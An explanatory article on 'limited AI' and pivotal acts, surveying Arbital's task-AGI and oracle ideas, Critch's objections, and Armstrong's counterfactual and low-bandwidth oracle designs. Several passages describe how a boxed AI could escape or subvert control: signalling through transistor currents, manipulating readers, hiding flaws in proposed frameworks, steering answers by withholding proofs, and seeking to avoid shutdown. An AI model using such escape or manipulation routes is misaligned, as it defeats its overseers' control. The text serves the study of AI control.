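# Limited AI: finding a narrow, useful capability that makes a system much safer to build

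## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Limited AI is artificial intelligence whose builders have restricted its ability, knowledge, output or effort to make it safer to build and run. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment researchers expect AI to become far more capable than people, and doubt that anyone will learn in time how to give such a system goals it can safely pursue without limit. A weaker system is an obvious alternative, but restrictions strong enough to make it harmless also tend to make it useless, at least for the job these researchers care about, which is getting humanity safely past the arrival of much more powerful AI.

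Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed this as an open problem on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many of the alignment pages. A pivotal act is, roughly, an accomplishment that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The central question in Arbital's *Pivotal act* is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI could do it "and not some other things". Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the question is hard. Most interesting accomplishments seem to require general cognition, the ability to learn, model and plan across many domains. Most interesting goals also seem to require value identification, which means telling the system which outcomes people want, including everything that must not happen along the way.

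The Arbital pages date from about 2015 to 2017. According to a later forum post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the page on pivotal acts dates from 2015, but the term came up in discussion only from 2020 and spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* was last edited on 22 February 2017. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues continue the search in *The Scientist AI* (2026), which proposes limiting a system's means of acting and its pursuit of goals while letting its intelligence grow.

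### Why anyone asks

Making a safe AI is easy if it doesn't matter what the AI can do. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Neither will hurt anyone, but neither changes what other people go on to build. Yudkowsky compared AI research to dealing through a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good for humanity and some ruinous. Chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and the dealing continues past them until an ace appears or some unusual card stops the game. Companies would rather sell voice assistants than general AI, but this is not reassuring, because selling assistants does not prevent anyone from building general AI later.

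The other extreme is the complete solution, a powerful autonomous system whose goals are fully good. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* explains why an error in those goals would be so serious. On this view, intelligent life from Earth has two stable long-run states, extinction and superintelligence, and a sufficiently advanced system will probably keep whatever goals it starts with, so nobody could correct them later if they were wrong. Both premises are open to dispute, but if they are true, building the system first and fixing its bugs later looks unattractive.

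Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* argues that many safety proposals restrict a system so severely that it can't do anything about the larger danger, while proposals with enough impact to matter face all the usual safety problems, especially where the system has to act in the open-ended real world. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* argues that calling for humanity to build only harmless AI doesn't help, because humanity lacks the coordination to keep to one kind of AI indefinitely.

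### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The usual names for the options come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls Bostrom's genie a "task AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and adds the important condition that each order must be limited enough in scope to be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. An order to cure one disease could qualify, but an order to make the world as healthy as possible could not, because more effort would always achieve a little more. Arbital's *Oracle* treats oracles as a subtype of genie.

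One reason a task AGI might be safer than a sovereign is that it can ask its users questions before and during a task, although this helps only if it recognises that an order is ambiguous. Another reason is that its task is bounded in space and time, so the system can finish and have nothing further to gain, provided its builders have not given it a goal that rewards ever more effort.

Bounded tasks may also need only bounded powers. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas the builders of a task AGI could in principle stop its improvement at the level its tasks require. According to Arbital, however, being a task AGI does not automatically prevent self-improvement, and holding the system at a chosen level is a separate safety problem. Arbital's *Limited AGI* extends the point from material powers to cognitive ones, but warns that a general system does not keep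 its knowledge of cars and planes in separate modules that an engineer could set to different strengths.

The last reason is that a limited goal may be easier to convey than everything that people value, though even "cure cancer", with no dead patients and no other harmful side effects, is difficult to convey. Yudkowsky estimated that the total gain from moving from a sovereign to a task AGI was modest, and that it might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

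Task AGI also brings a new danger, moral hazard, because people who hold a powerful, obedient system are tempted to misuse it every day they own it. With a sovereign, the temptation falls mainly on the developers, during development. Yudkowsky also worried that people who begin with task AGI may never notice many of the problems. He advised them to list every problem a sovereign would raise, then check which ones a given task AGI makes easier.

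In the comments on the same page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that asking humans for each order adds much safety. He imagined altering a genie so that it consults a person only occasionally when the original would always do so, and otherwise predicts the reply and acts on it. If the original is safe, he argued, the altered version can fail catastrophically only through a wrong prediction, and the really bad outcomes are easy to predict. The genie doesn't need a sophisticated model of a person to foresee that she would not give an order that leads to her own death. A genie that really asks is also at a serious disadvantage, since people must take part in every medium-term and long-term decision.

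Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search might find a proposal that people would mistakenly approve and that would then kill them, even though the system had predicted their approval correctly. He also thought it much easier to specify "avoid needless side effects, and report the large ones you expect" than to specify human values as a whole, and more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie. Christiano's objection counts against the claim that a human must issue each task, but mostly not against the broader case for bounded tasks, because his alternative also works on short-term objectives.

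### Keeping dangerous thinking to a minimum

Limited orders do not by themselves limit a system's behaviour, mainly because very different goals call for many of the same subgoals, which is known as instrumental convergence. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the examples of a system that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds, and one that only keeps a button pressed for as long as possible. All three do better with more matter and energy, which the last can use to fortify the button and store fuel for repairs. More exactly, a class of strategies is convergent if, for the great majority of simply describable goals, the strategy with the highest expected score belongs to that class. (Arbital sets the majority at 90% and admits this is arbitrary.) The system needs no separate drive for power, just as an airline passenger doesn't need to enjoy buying tickets. This is only a default,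 so engineers could in principle build an exception, but they would have to do it on purpose. Yudkowsky did not expect the machine learning of 2016 to show the effect yet. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems will seek power.

For a limited system this means that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown can turn up as steps in almost any task. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* rejects, as a primary plan, letting the system look for such steps and blocking whatever it finds. If the builders disconnect a computer to keep a system off the internet, but the system still searches for a way online, safety depends on that search failing. The builders then have to guard against routes they may never have imagined. One far-fetched example is a program that produces mobile-phone signals by varying its own memory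 accesses. It is better to build a system that never starts the search. Arbital condenses this advice for limited systems to "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure that the search returns the right answer. Physical barriers are still a sensible backup, just as a nuclear plant has a containment shell even though it is not meant to melt down.

The advice is hard to follow because a general search for ways to fetch coffee will, if the system is clever enough, include ways to avoid being switched off before the coffee arrives. Engineers want the system to search for ways to fetch coffee without also searching for ways to stay on, and Arbital calls how to do this a major open problem. Hiding the off-switch from the system is not an obvious fix, because the best explanation of what the system observes may well include an off-switch.

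Arbital's *Minimality principle* turns the same concern into a rule for choosing the task. The builders of the first sufficiently advanced AI should pick the least dangerous plan that will stop later systems from destroying the world, and they should measure danger by the thinking the plan requires of the AI. By that measure, a plan with alarming machinery that needs only routine engineering calculations can be safer than a plan with no machinery that needs a detailed understanding of how to influence people. Within the system, the rule favours searches that stay in one domain. A search for strategies across every domain may sometimes be unavoidable, but it should be rare and visible to the programmers, who should have to permit each one and check its results before anything else happens.

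### The double test

Arbital sets two conditions for any alternative to building aligned AI. It must be easier or safer than the easiest form of aligned AI that could perform a pivotal act, and it must change the situation enough to open a clear path to a good outcome. Because the comparison is with that easiest form, being safer than a sovereign is not enough.

A system's chance of success is the chance of building it safely multiplied by the chance that its capability, once safely built, is enough to change the situation. In an invented example, a general system has a 0.10 chance of being safe and a 0.90 chance of being capable enough, which gives 0.09. A restricted system has chances of 0.50 and 0.30, which gives 0.15, so the restricted system is the better choice in this example. The table varies these numbers, and its values are also invented.

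| Invented case | General system | Restricted system | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 | Restricted |
| Restriction removes more capability | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 | General |
| Restriction adds little safety | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.11 × 0.30 = 0.033 | General |
| Safety is much harder for both | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 | Restricted |
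| General system is easier than feared | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 | General |
| Nearly harmless and nearly useless | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 | General |

Restricting a system is worthwhile when it multiplies the chance that the system is safe by more than it divides the chance that the system is sufficient. In the starting case, safety rises fivefold and sufficiency falls to a third. Making safety much harder for both systems doesn't change those ratios, so a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" could still be worth taking. But if the general system has a 0.40 chance of being safe, even a perfectly safe restricted system would be the worse choice, with a 0.30 chance of being both safe and sufficient, compared with 0.36 for the general system.

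Yudkowsky allowed that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify, so that a sovereign would be only about 1% harder to build than a cautious genie. Restricting the system would then gain little safety for the capability it gives up. The row where safety rises from 0.10 to 0.11 shows a similar case, in which the restricted system would need about a 0.82 chance of sufficing to break even.

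The multiplication leaves out how bad each failure is. An unsafe restricted system may do less damage than an unsafe general one because it can do less, and this favours restriction more than the multiplication shows. In the starting case, the restricted system is safe but insufficient 35% of the time. That outcome leaves humanity roughly where it was, with other projects still under way.

### Three forms an answer could take

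Arbital asks for a task that would make great progress on the larger problem and that a limited AI could perform. The system would need to have at least one of these properties:

1. Its goal is exceptionally easy to specify with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. This would avoid some of the cases in which an extreme or unforeseen outcome earns a high score and defeats the purpose.
2. Its builders can make it from known algorithms, and it does not improve itself. They then need not work out how a system could rewrite its own code and keep its goals intact.
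3. It has so few options that people can know them all, and yet those options include a trustworthy solution that nobody would find otherwise.

The easily specified goal depends on somebody separately finding a trustworthy way to keep the system's side effects small. The known-algorithm system likewise depends on a trustworthy way to build an agent of that type. An answer of either form would therefore solve only part of the safety problem. The small option space has no such condition, but a system limited in this way is hard to make useful. For example, a provability oracle, which would reveal only whether a given theorem has a machine-checked proof, may be containable in this sense, but nobody has described a use for it that changes the situation.

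Yudkowsky also meant to list what goes wrong when somebody says "We just need AI that does X!", but his "Additional difficulties" section contains only a note to fill it in later.

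## What would count as useful enough

A restricted system passes the double test only if it changes the overall situation, so the test depends on what counts as changing it. Arbital defines a pivotal act as one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can check a prediction that far ahead, so in practice researchers rely on a second description from the same page, which says that a pivotal act either secures a win or drastically raises the probability of one. Winning means getting safely past the arrival of superintelligence with most of the future's potential value intact.

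Until late 2021 the word "pivotal" also covered disasters. An AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event, and so did an AI preventing this. This made simple questions hard to discuss, because someone who asked for the easiest pivotal act could be told, correctly but uselessly, that destroying the world is easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor changed the page with Yudkowsky's agreement. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good events, "existential catastrophe" to bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" to both. Readers of older texts on limited AI have to check which sense the writer meant.

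### Why the definition has a guard

Arbital treats "pivotal act" as a guarded term, meaning that people should resist stretching it. They may be tempted to stretch it when somebody shows that a project matters less than its supporters had hoped, because the supporters can nearly always find a less direct way in which it is still relevant. For example, Google Maps might get alignment researchers to work faster, and a provability oracle would advance mathematics, which alignment research uses.

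In one example from the Arbital page, a funder who worries that advanced AI could wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write about robotic vehicles putting truck drivers out of work, because he knows he can finish that paper. He argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to prevent an AI arms race. Every step may be true, but truckers' jobs are one of a great many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on relations between countries, so very little of the effect is left by the end. Arbital describes this as an input into a large pool with many other inputs. It calls the tactic a bait-and-switch, because the applicant uses the importance of preventing human extinction to justify work that hardly affects the risk.

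The guard would be unnecessary if people could reliably measure and compare how much each project helps. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, so he wanted a rule that people could apply by judgement. He also thought that important problems often stay neglected because they are frightening to start on. For example, a researcher who tries to describe an agent that rewrites its own code and provably keeps its goals might make no progress. That risk is a drawback, but it justifies the trucking paper only if no neglected and workable project would achieve more.

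### What passes and what fails

Arbital's most detailed example of a success starts with a behaviourist genie, a task AGI that is allowed to reason about matter in depth but not to model human minds in detail. Its users ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and the genie works out how to build one without simulating whole brains as test cases. The users then run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of research takes less than four days.

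Uploading doesn't solve the alignment problem. The fifty researchers still have to do that, and they might fail. Arbital counts it as pivotal because there would otherwise be no uploads at all, and because the researchers exchange a rushed race against other AI projects for practically unlimited time to check their work. The page argues that this could by itself decide whether a later AI achieves nearly all of the future's possible value or nearly none. (Whether anyone could build the device safely is a different question.)

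A task AGI would also pass if it prevented all hostile superintelligences from arising, even temporarily, as long as the collateral damage was acceptable. Designing nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) would also be pivotal if it gave the AGI's operators a direct route to another accomplishment on the list. The trucking paper fails because its effect is so diluted, and it would fail even if the chain of argument were shorter.

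Arbital counts human intelligence enhancement as useful enough if the best enhanced people are qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. Enhancement fails if it is extremely expensive, adds the equivalent of five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is borderline. Arbital doesn't explain these verdicts, but the likely reason is that only the first kind would produce researchers unlike any the world already has. The gene therapy would increase the number of capable people, and perhaps improve politics, without making the smartest people any smarter.

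Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers) and making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be useful enough. Although the first two would be historic achievements, AI projects would carry on as before after any of the three, and nobody would know much more about how to make them safe. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is borderline, presumably because its value depends on how well it works and how long it lasts. If it caught every dangerous project for as long as the danger continued, it would clearly change the situation.

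### Reading the deck of cards

Yudkowsky's card-deck analogy also gives a rough idea of how large a change has to be. Good superintelligences are red aces and ruinous ones are black aces. A joker that permanently kept every ace from appearing would be astronomically significant but not necessarily good, since it would rule out the red aces too. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though more cards would still be dealt. Uploading the researchers is supposed to have this kind of effect.

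According to Arbital, a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Adding or removing an ordinary card would not be pivotal either, nor would dealing the deck 1% faster or slower.

Arbital doesn't say where the threshold falls between one percentage point and eighty. The comparison can also make the one-point card look less valuable than it is. If a black ace kills everybody, one percentage point is worth about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. The argument for a higher bar has to be the practical one that a one-point change can't be measured, so almost anyone can claim to have made one.

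### Melting all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a powerful enough act is an AI melting or burning every GPU (graphics processing unit) in the world. Developers use these chips to train large AI systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that he does not advocate doing this. He offered it as "a mild overestimate" of how powerful an act, and how much machine cognition, it would take to stop somebody else from destroying the world six months or three years later.

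He had two reasons for not recommending that anyone burn the GPUs. The nanomachines that hunted down the chips would have to operate in the open across the whole Earth, which would make them needlessly difficult to align. The example also has to overestimate how difficult an act is needed, because if nothing easier would work, burning the GPUs would be the right answer and he could no longer disown it. He wanted an example he could disown because every pivotal act he knew of was outside the range of policies that people will respectably discuss in public.

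Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how someone could use them to align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately because the system they describe either couldn't do anything that powerful or wouldn't be easy to align if it could. He also claims that no system weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act, but that claim needs a separate argument. He sets a far lower bar for safety than for usefulness, and would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

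Destroying the chips once would not be enough, since manufacturers could make more. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said the nanomachines would also have to stop anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU, so that development would stay suspended until somebody chose to unlock it. Others doubted that even this would work, because ordinary processors can do much of the same work and chip designers could learn to disguise new AI hardware. Yudkowsky thought a system with such abilities could take further steps to maintain the ban. But he didn't see how the world would realistically get into this position, because he couldn't picture the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, knowingly going along with any deliberate pivotal act.

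### Critch's objection to acting alone

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that humanity needs a very large change of course, but he objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI system for all of it. He accepts that artificial general intelligence could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe version if the world allows it. But he rejects the idea that the first laboratory to build a safe version should therefore use it to shut down the others by force. He argued in an early essay on the subject that, long before that point, the laboratory could demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

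Critch argues that much of the harm comes from the intention, whether or not anyone carries it out. According to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a laboratory known to be planning to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing to get there first. It would also have to recruit people willing to violate property law and national borders, and its chief executive would then have reason to worry that one of them might take the AI out on a thumb drive and turn it against the company in the name of some greater good. Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI spreading out of control on the internet, but he didn't want AI laboratories to do the planning.

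Critch's alternative is a pivotal outcome that many actors bring about in separate steps. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but what Critch calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own jurisdictions. He expects a process to be safer, because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and more practical, because people aren't repeatedly alarmed by somebody's plan to do so. He does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

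Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software to be unhackable, even through hardware flaws. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such measure would be. A commenter on Critch's essay pointed out that a pulse weapon might in practice be a missile, in which case a false alarm would mean firing one, possibly into another country.

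Another reply was that a process can be "safer" in the sense of being less likely to cause a disaster itself, yet may be more likely to be followed by one if the delay lets a less careful project finish first. The comparison was with American regulators early in the COVID-19 pandemic, who restricted testing, which prevented some harm from faulty tests but left the country with too few tests. This concern matters more the closer behind the less careful project is.

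Yudkowsky's questions are fair, and Critch had conceded that his example needed much more detail to be adequate. But the questions leave Critch's point about intentions unanswered, because a laboratory's plans affect its rivals and recruits whether or not a better plan exists.

Critch's proposal matters for limited AI mainly because it reduces what any one system has to do. One narrow system could find flaws in software, and another could look for suspicious patterns of computer use. Neither would qualify alone under Arbital's restriction, because each is only one contribution among many. They might qualify as parts of a complete plan, but somebody would have to write that plan and show that the parts are enough.

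### Is the line artificial?

Some critics would rather drop the concept of a "pivotal act". They argue that actions vary continuously in how much they help, so the term draws a sharp line where none exists. They also think it encourages people to look for heroic interventions, which rarely make complex systems safe. A nuclear power station is safe mainly because engineers have added protections at many points and stopped failures from spreading between them. Armed troops could have prevented the Chernobyl accident by storming the control room, but nobody would rely on such raids to keep a nuclear industry safe. The critics would look instead for steady pressures in the right direction, such as the commercial advantage of AI that does what its users want.

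Defenders of the concept answer that general facts about complex systems are weak evidence about an event as unusual as the arrival of superintelligence. They also complain that many plans sound helpful but would not end the danger even if all of them were carried out. A more moderate view is that no single step has to be decisive, as long as each belongs to a set that could work.

The critics are right that the line is a convention, since "drastically increase" is a matter of degree. The more important disagreement is over whether small improvements add up, and the answer depends on the case. In one invented example, five projects are each about to build a superintelligence, each has an independent 50% chance of destroying the world, and one failure is enough. The chance that everyone survives is about 3%. Making one project perfectly safe raises it only to 6%, and making four safe raises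 it to 50%. Nearly all the benefit comes from making the last few projects safe, so a measure that covers every project is worth far more than one that covers most. Yudkowsky expects a similar situation in *AGI Ruin*, with five more actors able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

Now suppose that a single dangerous AI has to get past five independent barriers, each of which stops it half the time. The first barrier cuts the risk from 100% to 50%, and the fifth only from about 6% to 3%. Here the early and partial measures remove most of the risk, so waiting for a decisive one would be a mistake. A clever enough AI might defeat all the barriers in the same way, in which case they would not be independent and would reduce the risk much less. Which example is closer to reality depends on how many projects can cause a catastrophe and how well defences hold up, neither of which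 can be determined from the definition of a pivotal act.

### Lower bars

Some people use "pivotal act" for anything that delays dangerous AI by years or decades. This is looser than Arbital's definition, but delay can sometimes be enough. In one exchange, people discussed destroying every factory that makes advanced chips. A generation later, the factories would be back or better algorithms would run on old hardware, and the world would face the same problem. But if catastrophe were otherwise six months to two years away, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. A delay of fixed length is pivotal only if someone has a plan that will work within it, such as a six-year plan for a six-year delay. Without a plan, the delay has to last as long as it turns out to be needed.

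By a different standard, AI is useful enough if it strengthens the defenders. One researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky wants trustworthy AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as untrustworthy AI could, so that people could hold their own against a smaller coalition that used dangerous systems freely. He also wants it to help with alignment research, agreements between laboratories, and ordinary lawmaking and enforcement. No single system has to save the world under this standard. It is still demanding because trustworthy systems have to keep up with their rivals across a wide range of work, so a safety restriction that made them much worse at that work would keep them from meeting it.

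The lowest standard is ordinary benefit, which a cure for cancer would easily meet, whatever one believes about superintelligence. But such a cure would not reduce the danger that worries Yudkowsky unless people who can get such benefits from narrow systems become willing to do without general ones.

The table applies these standards to four restricted systems, on the generous assumption that each one works as intended.

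| Restricted system | Pivotal act? | Buys time? | Strengthens defences? | Ordinary benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads researchers and runs them very fast | Yes | Yes, as research time | Yes, if they work on defence | Probably large |
| Monitors AI computing worldwide | Borderline | Yes, while governments enforce it | Yes | Small |
| Finds and repairs software flaws | No | Perhaps, if it makes AI models harder to steal | Yes | Yes |
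| Finds a cure for cancer | No | No | No | Very large |

Lowering the standard for usefulness favours restricted systems over general ones. In the invented starting case for the double test, suppose a weaker standard raises the restricted system's chance of being sufficient from 0.30 to 0.80. Its chance of being both safe and sufficient then rises from 0.15 to 0.40. The general system's can't rise above 0.10 under any standard, because it has only a 0.10 chance of being safe. But success under the weaker standard is also worth less. A restricted system that gives people two more years to solve the alignment problem meets that standard, but they still have to solve it in that time.

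## Systems that only answer questions

An oracle seems like a natural way to limit a powerful AI. It has no robots or bank accounts, it does nothing between questions, and people decide what to do with each answer. It might still be extremely useful, because people could ask it how to cure a disease or build a safer AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling such a system and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow approach, including that an oracle could manipulate the people it talks to.

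Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* tests the idea through a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an oracle, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could go wrong. Alice adds restrictions until Bob agrees that the system might be safe, but by then it has lost nearly everything that made it attractive. Yudkowsky wrote out the first half of the conversation and left the rest as notes.

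### Alice, Bob and the sealed box

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. People don't need to give it machinery or money, which removes the most direct ways for it to do harm. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether its builders can give it a stable goal of only answering questions, and that this goal is hard to formalise.

Restricting a system to answering questions also makes it much less useful. A task AGI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect the world from other AIs, at least temporarily, whereas people with an oracle would have to do that work themselves. They could ask the oracle to write the code for a task AGI, but an oracle that can do this is no easier to build safely than the task AGI itself. Bob says the restriction would clearly not be worthwhile if the oracle were only 0.01% safer, or 99.9% as difficult to build.

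Alice next puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Even an oracle with bad goals could not act directly on the Earth from there. It also could not run experiments, so its answers would depend on the data people had already given it. Bob points out that the radio signal depends on currents in the computer's transistors, which a much more intelligent system might learn to exploit. Alice responds by running the AI inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about the hardware. This makes the currents much harder to exploit, but presumably makes the oracle less useful for questions about computer hardware.

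The person reading the answers is still a way out. Alice proposes telling the AI nothing about humans, which would make manipulation harder but would rule out most questions about medicine, economics or politics. Bob thinks the AI could deduce a good deal about its makers from its own code. (Whether training can really keep such knowledge out of a system is a separate problem.)

So Alice limits the answer to a few bits, sent at a fixed time so that the delay can't carry a hidden message. That is too short for a persuasive speech or a blueprint, whether dangerous or useful. She would ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely past the arrival of advanced AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the reply. If the AI had bad goals, it could pick the policy that leads to a hostile successor, and he thinks it might be able to coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Even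 a few bits can have enormous consequences if people base a decision this important on them.

Alice's last design makes the answer checkable. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a collection of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. A formal proof in this theory is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can take centuries, but a small program can check one line by line without understanding the subject.

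In Alice's design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI sends its attempted proof to such a program. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys it. No human sees the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade anyone. The AI also can't pass off a false theorem as true unless the checker or the axioms are faulty.

Bob concedes that this "might actually work", but asks how knowing that the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof would save the world. Alice says the box could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob answers that researchers at MIRI almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and that when they do, settling it rarely takes them more than about a week. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems. The box would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's own field by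 only a week or a month.

Alice then suggests that the AI could also propose theorems, such as a framework for an AI design and a proof about it. Bob says this reopens the channel she had just closed, because an AI that writes the framework could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to take control.

### Does one box prove a rule?

According to Arbital, people often misjudge intuitively which restricted systems are much easier to build. By the time they correct the mistake, they have often given up so much capability that the system has no obvious use. Arbital therefore advises anyone who proposes a restricted AI to explain in detail how it would save the world, because the details will often show that the plan is unsafe or achieves very little.

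One imagined conversation can't establish how often this happens. Yudkowsky wrote both parts, and Alice accepts nearly every objection. Bob assumes that the box may contain a hostile superintelligence, so only the final design satisfies him. Somebody building a system about as capable as a good engineer might reasonably stop several steps earlier. He also judges usefulness partly by how one institute did research, and a field with many precisely stated open conjectures would gain more. The advice to spell out the use is still worthwhile, since anyone with a proposal can follow it and see whether a problem turns up.

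A commenter on the same page noted that the device is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good solver for satisfiability problems. Such a solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false and determines whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Because checking a proof is mechanical, a programmer can write a formula that has a solution exactly when a given theorem has a proof below a certain length. Conversely, whenever a formula has a solution, set theory can prove that it has one.

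This makes the box look more useful than Bob suggests, because engineers can express many design and scheduling problems as formulas. According to another comment, they can work out a solution from yes-or-no answers alone by asking whether there is a solution whose first variable is 1, and then continuing through the other variables. A formula with a thousand variables would take roughly a thousand questions.

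Using the box this way makes it less safe, however, because the AI can influence which solution its users get. The checker guarantees that every "yes" is true, but a "no" means only that no valid proof arrived, and the AI can always withhold one. Suppose a formula has two solutions, 101 and 010. Users get 101 if the AI proves that a solution can begin with 1. If it withholds that proof, they get 010 and don't know that there was another solution. A formula for a complicated design might have billions of solutions, and a hostile AI could steer its users to the one it preferred. The safety of Alice's box therefore depends on people asking it few questions, or questions where it doesn't matter which valid solution they get.

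### Changing what the oracle gains

Another approach is to let people read the answers but remove the oracle's reason to manipulate them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two such designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that escape earns it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle always chooses that answer. They also mention informal games in which a person playing an oracle persuades a supervisor to release it surprisingly often.

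Their counterfactual oracle answers as if it expected nobody ever to read what it writes. With some small probability, each question leads to an "erasure". In that case nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, measures how accurate the answer was and rewards the oracle. Otherwise the operators switch the oracle off with no reward, and only then read the answer. The reward is

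R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, F is the quantity people asked about, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting its honest expectation. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 costs the oracle 4 points on average, while answering 8 costs it 8. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the answers that earn a reward have no readers.

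Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction became public, customers and investors reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 without a published prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Publishing that prediction raises the actual profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is 1.8 too low.

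An oracle that earned its reward from published predictions could do better by answering 10.5. The profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the prediction would be perfectly accurate because publishing it changed the profit. In the experiment, the error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones, as expected under this design.

Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction is useful when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks hopes the prediction will turn out false because people acted on it. The paper also describes a variant in which the prediction is erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

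The counterfactual design is much less convenient for questions about what to do. If people want to know whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, or the reward system has nothing to measure. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world already changed by the second one's answer. If they asked for a plan to save the world, somebody would have to be ready to carry out and score the plan without reading it, which would be unsafe.

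The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its builders believe are safe. For example, they could ask which of several shares will perform best over the next week and use the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of shares on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week. With five shares, choosing the best one earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. This is close to Alice's "few bits", except that the reward covers only the current question. An oracle that cares about nothing else has no reason to help a future AI.

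People read this oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so it works best on questions where knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. It is less suited to picking shares, for instance, because naming a share could make investors buy it. Builders can also use the design when success is partly a matter of opinion. To decide which research project deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice alongside another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project did.

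Splitting a long answer between two such oracles can be dangerous. Suppose the builders are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. If two oracles supply 5 bits each, each could deliver half of a harmful message. Splitting the answer is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

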